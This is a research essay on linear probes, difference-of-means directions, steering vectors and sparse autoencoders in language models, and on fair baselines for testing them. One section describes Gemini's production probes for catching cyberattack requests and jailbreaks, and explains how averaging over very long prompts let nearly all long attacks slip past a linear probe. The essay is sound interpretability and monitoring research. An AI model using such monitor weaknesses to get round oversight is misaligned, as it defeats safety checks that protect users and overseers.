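Something like this may have happened in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026). The researchers took 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical notes and casual internet language. Using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they trained probes on 400 questions in the textbook style and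 tested them on the other 100 in all four styles.

Clinical notes, the least familiar style, are full of abbreviations and sentence fragments, and they were the hardest style for logistic regression on all four models. The difference of means did better on them with every model, by 0.070 on average, but did about 0.02 worse on the more familiar textbook style. When the probes read the first token of the answer instead of the last token of the question, both differences grew, to a gain of 0.118 on clinical notes and a loss of 0.072 on textbook prose.

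Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty in their logistic regression gave too much weight to the textbook style. It seems more likely that the penalty was too weak, because a stronger one would have moved the fitted direction towards the difference of means. Mishra and colleagues used scikit-learn's default setting, while Lee and colleagues got their best results with a penalty a thousand times stronger. The two settings aren't strictly comparable, since the effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the activations and the number of examples. But a better-tuned logistic regression might have matched the difference of means on clinical notes.

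Changing the training data had a similar effect to changing the probe. Training logistic regression on a mix of all four styles raised its AUROC on clinical notes by more than 0.12 for two of the models and by 0.03 to 0.04 for the other two. Neither remedy addresses the largest drop in the study, which occurred on questions from a different medical exam. AUROC fell by 0.21 on those questions, to 0.56, and rewriting them in the style of the original exam made no difference.

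### A million examples

If estimation error holds LDA back, enough data should fix the problem. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* provides enough data to check this. It had three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters answer trivia questions, sampling 32 answers per question. It then appended the word "True" or "False" to every answer and trained probes to detect whether that word was right. This gave 643,000 training examples for Gemma and 1.22 million each for Llama and Qwen.

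At first they fitted LDA for Llama and Qwen on only 20,000 examples. Using all of them raised the AUROC from 0.557 to 0.610 for Llama and from 0.599 to 0.632 for Qwen. We can check whether estimation error is large enough to explain this. If the ideal separation is $\delta$ and $g = d/n$, LDA fitted on $n$ independent Gaussian examples has a separation of about

$$\frac{\delta^2\sqrt{1-g}}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4g}}$$

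The term $4g$ comes from errors in the two averages, which the inverse matrix spreads over all $d$ coordinates. With $\delta$ taken from the full-data results, the formula gives AUROCs of 0.55 for Llama and 0.58 for Qwen with 20,000 examples, close to the observed 0.56 and 0.60. The formula also explains why weak signals need so much data, since a smaller $\delta^2$ requires a smaller $g$ for the noise to stop dominating.

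With all the data, little estimation error remained. There were 280 to 600 examples per coordinate, and the best amount of shrinkage changed the AUROC by at most 0.010. The covariance itself mattered a great deal. Ignoring all correlations between coordinates, as naive Bayes does, lowered LDA's validation AUROC from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65. The difference of means also did poorly, at 0.54–0.66.

A small neural network still beat LDA by 0.05 on Gemma, 0.08 on Llama and 0.10 on Qwen. Estimation error in the covariance can't explain this gap, so linear probes were missing something on this task.

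The labels may be the reason. An example is positive if the answer is correct and the appended word is "True", or if the answer is wrong and the word is "False". Suppose the model stores correctness in one coordinate and the appended word in another, each as 1 or −1. The positive examples are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negative ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and no linear probe can separate them. A neural network can separate them by combining the two coordinates. The researchers chose these labels so that a probe couldn't succeed by noticing the length or style of an answer, and they acknowledge that their neural network may be combining features this way. Its lead may therefore come from their choice of labels rather than from any curvature in how models represent correctness. This could also be why the neural network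 gained nothing in the study by Lee and colleagues, whose labels didn't require combining features.

The researchers also tested the probes, without retraining, on two other question sets. The neural network scored highest in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, where the difference of means scored 0.672, LDA 0.595 and the neural network 0.573. This looks like the clinical notes result, but it is weaker evidence because the models often asked for clarification instead of answering, and the automatic grading counted that as a wrong answer. The difference of means beat LDA on both new question sets with Qwen but on neither with Gemma or Llama, so it isn't reliably more robust.

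### How the gaps change with the amount of data

The table compares the four studies on roughly the kind of text that each used for training. The gains are in AUROC.

| Task | Training examples | Gain of the best fitted linear probe over the difference of means | Further gain from a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics (AxBench) | 144 | 0.00 | Not tested |
| Medical answers | 800 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
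| Hallucinated answers | 3,300 to 16,000 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Models' own trivia answers | 643,000 to 1.22 million | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The difference of means matches more sophisticated probes only when examples are scarce, as estimation error would predict. But this pattern comes from four studies with different tasks and models, which isn't enough to establish a trend. Comparisons within single studies are stronger evidence, because only the number of examples or the treatment of the covariance changed. The gains from neural networks don't follow the number of examples, which fits the idea that those gains depend on the labels.

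### Probes in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem, which Google had to solve when it put probes into Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores over the prompt. If 90 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 are harmful, they carry one ten-thousandth of the weight in the average and barely change it.

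The table shows how several detectors handled prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The last column is a weighted error over all the tests. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues used short prompts to set every probe's cut-off.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
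| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Same linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The first two rows use the same fitted weights and differ only in how they combine the token scores. Taking the highest score instead of the average reduces the share of attacks missed from 99% to under 2%, and the share of jailbreaks (short harmful prompts in disguise) missed from 70% to 3%. So the linear direction contained much of the necessary information, which averaging lost. But taking the highest score over a million tokens also picks up accidental peaks, which explains the false alarms. The attention probes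 in the table, which learn how much each token counts and also include a small neural network, avoid most of these false alarms.

Estimation error explains little of this result, because the simple probe failed due to its pooling rule, not noisy weights. In typical runs, the best design's weighted error was 3.9 percentage points lower than the linear probe's, while choosing the best of 100 random starting points usually lowered error by about 0.3 points. The best designs beat the linear probes in every resampling of the runs, but the error bars are wide, and Kramár and colleagues couldn't distinguish those designs from one another. Changing the training data also worked. An ordinary attention probe did just as well after training on long prompts, but that training took 22 times as much compute.

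### Straight lines and easy tasks

Simple probes might also do well because models store concepts along straight lines. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture of language models forces them to. The last step of a language model is linear, since it multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix to compute a score for each possible next token. Attention, which moves information between tokens, also applies linear maps to the activations it reads. If such a step reads a concept by computing $w \cdot h$, it can use only the information about the concept that lies along the direction $w$, whatever the context.

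This is true but assumes most of what it is supposed to explain. The theorem covers only concepts that a linear step can read in every context, and doesn't show which concepts those are. A model might use a concept such as deception only inside its nonlinear layers.

Saurez and colleagues trained a small model to do division in modular arithmetic and replaced its linear last step with a neural network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but in some training runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. So a model with a nonlinear last step can store its answer in a form that linear probes can't read well. This supports their view that linear steps make linear storage more likely, at least for information the model is about to output.

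If models store information linearly, that would explain why neural network probes often do little better than linear ones. It can't explain why the difference of means matches logistic regression on small datasets, because both methods are linear. Both look for a single direction and differ only in how they estimate it, so estimation error matters in that comparison. The two explanations are compatible because they apply to different comparisons.

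Simple probes may also tie with sophisticated ones because the task is easy. If we triple the distance between the classes in the two-coordinate example, the difference of means has an AUROC of 0.97 and LDA has 0.99. The difference of means still captures only 80% of the available separation, but the gap in AUROC has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.02. An easy task must explain part of the tie on AxBench, where counting words was nearly enough. It doesn't explain the medical results, where AUROCs were below 0.81 and logistic regression still led by only 0.02 on textbook prose. Probes also don't always tie when the best score is high. The best probe for hallucinations reached 0.952, while the difference of means reached only 0.834.

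### Where the forecasting analogy fails

The analogy with combining forecasts works best for the choice between a difference of means and LDA, but even there it isn't exact. A plain average of forecasts needs no data to set its weights, whereas the difference of means has to learn from labelled examples how much each coordinate should count. It is closer to weighting each forecast by its estimated accuracy while ignoring how the forecasts' errors are related.

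The analogy doesn't fit SAEs, the most prominent methods that simple ones have beaten. SAE weights are trained without labels, so a shortage of labels affects only the choice of latents. On shifted prompts, SAE probes did worse than simple methods even with thousands of labelled examples, probably because the SAE had discarded information that more labels can't restore.

Data are also much easier to get in this field. A forecaster may have to wait decades for enough observations, but the 6,400 examples that LDA needs to break even would cost about 36 cents at the price Wu and colleagues estimated for AxBench. For concepts that a language model can write about on request, researchers could therefore often remove estimation error as a limit by generating more examples. Estimation error is harder to avoid for the behaviour that safety researchers most want to detect, such as real attacks or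 a model deceiving its users, because genuine examples are rare and generated ones may differ from them in ways that a probe can learn.

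## Why can a direction that detects a concept well steer badly?

In AxBench, the linear probe nearly tied for first at detection but was close to the bottom at steering. The difference of means detected concepts equally well and steered more than twice as well. A shortage of data can't easily explain this, because noise that made the probe's direction worse should have hurt its detection too. Neuroscientists had a similar problem when interpreting linear models of brain recordings.

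### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish between filters and patterns. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from noisy recordings as accurately as possible, as a device must do to read a paralysed patient's intention and let them communicate. A pattern gives the amount by which each measurement changes when the signal changes. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs a pattern, because they have to know where the activity comes from. A filter can put a large weight on a measurement that contains no signal, because subtracting that measurement cancels noise in another.

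Suppose a model's first coordinate records how much a text is about apple trees plus how formal it is, and the second records only how formal it is. Texts about apple trees are no more or less formal than others, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Let formality have a variance of 1, and give each coordinate a little noise of its own, with a variance of 0.1. The covariance matrix within each class is then

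$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and LDA's direction, $\Sigma^{-1}(1, 0)$, is proportional to (1.1, −1). It subtracts the second coordinate to remove formality from the first, which raises the AUROC from 0.75 for the difference of means to 0.95. But the weight of −1 doesn't mean that texts about apple trees have a low second coordinate.

To turn a filter into a pattern, one calculates how each coordinate varies with the filter's output, which means multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix. For LDA, this gives

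$$\Sigma\, w_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The covariance matrix of all the texts together also includes the gap between the classes. Using it changes only the length of the result. If a share $p$ of the texts contain the concept and $\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, that matrix is $\Sigma + p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$, and multiplying it by $w_{\text{LDA}}$ gives

$$\left(1 + p(1-p)\,\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\right)\Delta$$

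where the bracket is a positive number. The difference of means is therefore the pattern that belongs to LDA's filter. This is a reason to steer with it even when there is enough data to estimate the covariance perfectly. Adding it changes an activation in the way that the concept changes activations on average in real texts.

In the example, LDA's direction rescaled to length 1 is (0.74, −0.67). Adding it lowers the second coordinate almost as much as it raises the first, so the model may write less formally as well as more about apple trees. The effect on the concept depends on how the later layers use the two coordinates. If they use only the first, the LDA direction has 74% of the effect of a difference of means of the same length. If they subtract the second from the first, as a good detector would, it has 141% of the effect. The algebra alone therefore doesn't prove that the difference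 of means steers better, because that depends on the model.

### Detection and steering peak in different places

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this on three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared a whole family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

This is LDA with shrinkage, and a larger $\lambda$ brings the direction closer to the difference of means. Here $\lambda$ is expressed as a multiple of $\tau$, the average variance per coordinate. At $\lambda = \tau$, a direction with average variance gets half the weight of one with no variance. At $\lambda = 32\tau$, it gets only 3% less weight than one with no variance, but a direction with 1,000 times the average variance gets about 1/32 of the weight. So large values of $\lambda$ correct only for the few directions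 that vary most.

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness, using questions and answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, using Yelp reviews. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the gap between the model's scores for the true answer and the highest-scoring false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". They also measured how much each push changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences, and compared all the directions at strengths that caused the same change. Otherwise a direction could show a larger steering effect just by disrupting the model's predictions more.

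The table shows which $\lambda$ worked best for each purpose. The last two columns give the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ relative to that of the difference of means. Detection is at or near its best at this $\lambda$.

| Concept and model | Best $\lambda/\tau$ for detection | Best $\lambda/\tau$ for steering | Relative effect at $\lambda = \tau$ | Same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
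| Truthfulness, Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3 | 32 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six cases, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that detected best. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and layer. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the difference of means had no useful effect on truthfulness. Estimation error can't explain why the two directions differ. Sadeghi and Becker's best detectors reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on new texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means, even though there were fewer examples than coordinates.

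A simple geometric rule accounts for much of the result. It assumes that only the part of a push along the difference of means affects the behaviour. Directions near the detection end have a cosine similarity of just 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, so under this rule most of the push has no effect. These directions also disturb unrelated text less, but they can be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which isn't enough to compensate. The rule predicted the best region for steering in all six cases, although it underestimated how well many of the directions steered Gemma.

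The difference of means was not always the best direction for steering. For sentiment, a direction in between had 27% to 56% more effect on new reviews. Most of this gain seems to come from a mismatch in the texts. The probes used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, however, matching the texts reduced the effect of the difference of means by two thirds, and even the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ then steered better.

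The split was also weak for a third concept, "unknown", which separates questions that the model can't answer from those it can. Steering towards it makes the model say "I don't know" more often. On questions that the unsteered model got wrong without settling on one answer, the difference of means raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best detector raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points.

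These experiments are good evidence that the best detector is usually not the best steering vector, but weaker evidence of how large the gap would be at the strengths researchers use to bring a topic into a reply. They used very weak steering and, except for "unknown", measured probabilities instead of the text the model writes.

### Steering without knowing how the model reads a concept

Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, gives a different argument for the difference of means. Belrose supposes that the later layers read the model's version of a concept as $\beta \cdot h + \alpha$, where $\beta$ is unknown. This version may differ from the researcher's, since labels for truth, for example, may include common human misconceptions. The only assumption about $\beta$ is that the model's read-out would predict the researcher's labels at least slightly better than a constant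 guess.

$\beta \cdot \Delta$ must therefore be positive. If it were zero or negative, the read-out would on average be no higher on texts labelled as having the concept than on the others. The usual loss functions are convex, so replacing each score with its class average never increases the loss. Since the averages would be equal or in the wrong order, replacing both with a single constant wouldn't increase it either. The read-out would then be no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption.

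Adding a vector $u$ changes the read-out by $\beta \cdot u$. If $u$ points along $\Delta$, the change is always in the intended direction. Any other $u$ has a part perpendicular to $\Delta$, where the assumption doesn't constrain $\beta$, so for some permitted $\beta$ it moves the read-out the wrong way. In this sense the difference of means is worst-case optimal. In the apple-tree example, if $\beta = (1, 2)$, the difference of means raises the read-out by 1, while LDA's direction lowers it by 0.6.

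The worst case is extreme, though. A model with $\beta = (1, 2)$ would respond mostly to formality, and its read-out would have an AUROC of only 0.59 for apple trees. If we knew $\beta$, the best vector of a given length would be $\beta$, so a model that read concepts as well as the best detector would respond most to the detector's direction. The theorem guarantees only the sign of the change, since the read-out may be arbitrarily weak. It assumes that the later layers read the concept linearly and in the same way in every text, and it ignores the push's other effects.

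### When steering backfires

Steering with the difference of means often backfires in practice. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested it on Llama 2-7B-Chat with multiple-choice questions about 36 behaviours. One behaviour is a preference for small, immediate rewards, and a typical question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun recorded the model's activations on 250 questions, once with each of the two answers filled in, and averaged the differences. Braun then added this vector to the activations on 500 new questions and measured how the model's preference between the answers changed.

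Steering moved the preference in the intended direction on average, but in the opposite direction on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

One of two geometric measures that predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer is how closely the differences for individual questions align with their average. If two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), they are just as long, but the average is only (1, 0) and the similarity falls to 0.32, so the vector describes neither question well. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable of the 36 behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

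The other measure is the separation between the two classes of activations along the difference of means. Behaviours with a larger separation were easier to steer. Behaviours that are easier to detect therefore tend to be easier to steer, even though, for a single behaviour, the direction that detects best usually steers worse than the difference of means.

More data would probably not have helped. For most behaviours, a vector built from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500, although the overlap between the two samples inflates this figure. Braun also tried seven ways of drawing out the behaviour, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, but none was clearly better at steering. Instructions and examples did make the individual differences agree much more closely. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning sign, but raising agreement doesn't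 make a behaviour steerable.

Braun concludes that a single constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents in a nonlinear way. The results fit this explanation but don't test it, because Braun steered only with the difference of means. LDA separated the answers completely even for a behaviour that was hard to steer, but this doesn't show that a better linear direction exists. Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit LDA, and with 4,096 coordinates LDA can separate almost any 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels.

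### Directions that the later layers ignore

A direction can be closely tied to a concept without having any influence on what the model writes. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the influence of a steering vector $v$ into three factors. They measure a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that express it. For a small push, this probability changes by approximately

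$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\text{Corr}_p(r,\, Jv)$$

Here $Jv$ is the change the push causes in the score of each possible next token. The indicator $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. $\sigma_p$ and $\text{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation across tokens, weighted by their current probabilities $p$.

The factor $\sigma_p(Jv)$, called capacity, is close to zero if the later layers barely respond to the direction. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the next-token predictions were sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the available dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. A difference-of-means vector had 26% more capacity than a linear probe of the same length and 90% more than a random vector.

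A gap of 26% seems too small to explain the probe's poor steering, since a researcher could compensate by steering harder. But Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. These steered 17% to 118% better than ordinary probes, depending on the model, and were only 3% less accurate at detection. This is more direct evidence than the comparison with the difference of means, because both kinds of probe learn from labels in the same way. Ordinary probes evidently rely partly on traces of the concept that have little effect on the output, though probes can detect the concept almost as well without those traces.

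The correlation, called alignment, is positive if the push raises the scores of the concept's tokens relative to others. Shafran and Geva found that the same vector could be well aligned in one context and badly aligned in another, where it made the concept less likely. This finding contradicts Belrose's assumption that the model processes a concept the same way in every context. The finding may explain why steering backfired on so many of Braun's questions, although the two studies used different models and concepts.

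For some properties, there may be no direction that causes them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction to steer a model toward correct answers, including a probe's weights, the difference of means and three trained methods. None changed the success rate consistently on new questions. One trained method raised its reward during training but did no better than a random vector on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, but the result is plausible because a model may have an internal sign that its answer is wrong, and changing that sign doesn't supply the right answer.

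### Why strong pushes damage the text

The remaining factor, $\sigma_p(r)$, is the responsiveness, which depends only on the context. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of $q$, it equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a conversation about gardening, words about apple trees might have a probability of 2%, which gives a responsiveness of 0.14. In a conversation about job interviews, their probability might be 0.01%, which gives a responsiveness of 0.01, so the same small push has about one-fourteenth of the effect.

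A researcher can compensate by pushing harder, but the side effects grow faster than the benefit. To raise the probability of these words to 10%, their scores must rise relative to those of other words by about 1.7 in the gardening conversation and about 7 in the job interview. If scores rise in proportion to the strength of the push, the push must be about four times as strong in the job interview. For pushes that aren't too large, the total disturbance to the model's predictions grows with the square of the strength, so it is about 17 times as great in the job interview as in the gardening conversation.

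Shafran and Geva found that steering does little to promote unlikely tokens before fluency suffers. As long as the model kept 80% of the maximum fluency rating, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that had already been among the likeliest 2.5%. In Llama and Mistral, much stronger steering did promote unlikely tokens, but fluency had fallen below 60% by then. In Gemma and Qwen, even strong steering mostly favoured tokens that were already likely. Random vectors showed the same pattern, so the limit seems to depend more on the context than on the choice of vector.

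Braun mentions two other possible causes of damage. A strong push may produce activations unlike any the later layers processed during training, and a vector that mixes the concept with other features changes those features too. A prompt doesn't cause either problem in the same way, since it can make words about apple trees likely by changing the context itself. This may be one reason prompting did so well on AxBench.

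## How should a new method be tested against a simple one?

SAE probes lost much of their lead once researchers added an attention probe to the comparison, and a steering vector that had scored near zero in AxBench beat ReFT-r1 after retuning. In both cases the ranking depended on the test setup. Comparisons tend to go wrong in a few ways, and researchers can often estimate the size of the error beforehand.

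### Baselines that nobody tuned

Researchers tune their own method extensively and often run the baseline with settings from an earlier paper. This can lower the baseline's score by more than any real difference between the methods, as happened with the steering vector that Wu and colleagues had tuned for detection.

A fair test gives every method about the same number of settings to try, and chooses among them using the metric that will be used to compare the methods. Kantamneni and colleagues allowed ten settings for each probing method, such as ten designs for the small neural network. The layer is also a setting, and they ran all 113 datasets at layer 20, where the ordinary probes did best. A reader of Subhash and Josh's post objected that a badly chosen layer hurts SAE probes more than ordinary probes, and proposed choosing each method's layer from several options. Another commenter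 agreed in principle but expected little change. Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the SAEs an advantage by deciding which ones to use after looking at test scores averaged over all the datasets.

### The best of 14 settings

Choosing a setting by its test score makes a method look better than it is, because the winner is partly the setting with the luckiest measurement. Suppose a steering method works equally well at 14 strengths, with a true score of 0.50 at each, and a researcher measures each score with a standard error of 0.05. The largest of 14 independent normal errors is on average 1.70 standard errors above zero, so the best strength will appear to score about

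$$0.50 + 1.70 \times 0.05 = 0.585$$

The bias grows slowly with the number of settings, from 0.06 for five to 0.085 for 14 and 0.12 for 84. A new method with 84 combinations of settings would appear to beat an equally good baseline with 14 by almost 0.04. The bias is smaller if the errors are partly shared, for example because some instructions are hard at every strength. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the bias for 14 settings falls from 0.085 to 0.06.

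Splitting the data removes the bias. The researcher picks the strength with the highest score on one half of the instructions and reports its score on the other half. If each half gives a standard error of 0.05, the winner still appears to score 0.585 on the half used to choose it. But the errors on the other half did not affect the choice, so the expected score there is 0.50. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data.

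The bias can be much larger when researchers choose a setting for each concept separately, because each choice rests on so little data. Suppose a method's replies score 1.2 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, at every strength. Its true score is 0.24, about the same as the difference of means. If its replies at different strengths were independent, the best of 14 strengths would average 0.64 on the five instructions that AxBench uses for choosing. Averaging over 500 concepts wouldn't remove the bias, because it is upward for every concept. Wu and colleagues avoided it by scoring the chosen strength on five other instructions.

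When a vote across all cross-validation folds decides the final setting, as in the study by Xenos and colleagues, every prompt influences the choice. Scoring that setting on the same prompts would therefore bring back part of the bias.

Forecasters can't split their data at random, because a model would then train on data from after the periods it forecasts. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (Billakanti and Shin, 2025) set its thresholds and penalties on data up to 1989 and kept them fixed while forecasting 1990 to 2024.

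### Five datasets or 113

A lead on a few tasks may not survive on others, or even on a second run of the same ones. From the standard deviation $s$ of his five scorings of the same SAE, Chanin calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor 2.78 comes from the $t$ distribution for five runs, and $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores. For probes with one latent, the threshold is 0.035 with SAEBench's original five datasets and 0.004 with the 113 datasets. The extra datasets explain only part of this drop, because the newer test also tunes its penalty by cross-validation. For probes with five latents, the thresholds are much closer, at 0.012 and 0.008.

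This covers only the noise in scoring. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each. On nine of the 34 scores he examined, a different variant won with each seed. Only seven of the 34 reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measure only reconstruction. Someone who trained each variant once would often have picked a winner that came first only because of its seed.

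### Metrics that reward the wrong thing

In one SAEBench test, a researcher trains a probe on data with a false association, such as every doctor being a man, then deletes the SAE latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Chanin found that this score sometimes fell as an SAE trained for longer. He also built a perfect dictionary from the known features of an artificial dataset, and 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it did. He recommends that people stop using the test.

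More data can't fix a metric like this, but researchers can detect the fault by testing the metric on cases where they already know which should score higher. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) did this for SAEs on an image model, scoring trained SAEs, an untrained one and random activations. Three commonly used metrics failed to clearly separate the trained SAEs from the rest, and only TAPAScore and the paper's own matching scores succeeded.

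A sound metric can also fail to distinguish between methods when nearly all of them score close to the maximum. Probes with 16 latents were more than 99% accurate on single features for nearly all of Chanin's SAEs, although the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

A single average can hide that each method is better at something different. Billakanti and Shin turned economic indicators into yes-or-no warning signals, fed them to a penalised logistic regression, and compared it with boosted trees trained on the original indicators. Forecasting three months ahead, the regression had a mean squared error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the trees. The regression did better during recessions (0.222 against 0.513) but worse in normal times (0.031 against 0.015), so someone who mainly wanted to avoid false alarms might choose the trees. A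 steering study should likewise report the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency separately, along with the score of the unsteered model, which serves the same purpose as the naive forecast in M4. Human ratings of a sample can show whether the judge's mistakes favour one method.

### Surface cues and random labels

A high score on AxBench's detection task may depend little on the model's internals, because counting words does nearly as well. The simplest check is to train a classifier on the suspected cue alone and see how much the probe adds to it. Researchers can also plant a cue. Xenos and colleagues over-represented one topic and found that the unfiltered steering vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with that topic's direction, compared with 0.07 for their filtered vector.

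An older check is to train probes on random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

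| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The large network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real labels, but it memorised so well that we can't learn anything about ELMo from this lead. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first).

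*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this check because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but keeps a single label in the control, which makes the control a trivial memorisation task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the model's weights were random. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the model as well as on how well the probe memorises.

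What gets randomised matters even more. If each text in AxBench were given a random label, no classifier could predict the labels of new texts better than chance. The control AUROC would then be 0.5, and even the word counter would pass with high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model represents the property. That conclusion is justified only if the random labels preserve the cue that might be helping the probe.

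*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate internal states that led to success on a task from those that led to failure. Some positions in the text had higher success rates than others, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among the states at each position, which kept each position's success rate the same. The real probes beat their controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't explain all of their success, although some other cue still might.

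### Random models and random dictionaries

SAEs learn without labels, so a control has to randomise something else. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge which marked words had activated the latent. For the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

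The scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced every word's input with fresh noise, so the scoring method did work. But a random network still passes on information about the input word, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to label. A good label score therefore isn't evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. The trained and random models did differ in the range of tokens their latents responded to. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range, while in random models they mostly responded to one token or a few.

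In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the SAE while keeping the language model unchanged. One version, which could move each decoder direction only a limited distance from its random start, came close to a fully trained SAE on several measures. It scored 0.79 on reconstruction, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. On a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others, it scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72. Average label scores were 0.87 for the random baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs.

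Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match trained SAEs, but their own significance tests are less clear-cut. Over three training runs each, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Versions with completely fixed random directions also did much worse at editing, scoring 0.55 to 0.59. But the partly random version remains a problem for the editing test, because it still scored 0.68 when its directions could move even less, leaving room for a learned component of only 0.31.

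If a method clearly beats its random version, it has learned something the metric can detect, though not necessarily the model's own concepts. If it doesn't, its score on that metric isn't evidence for the method. The method could still be good, because the metric may not detect what the method learned.

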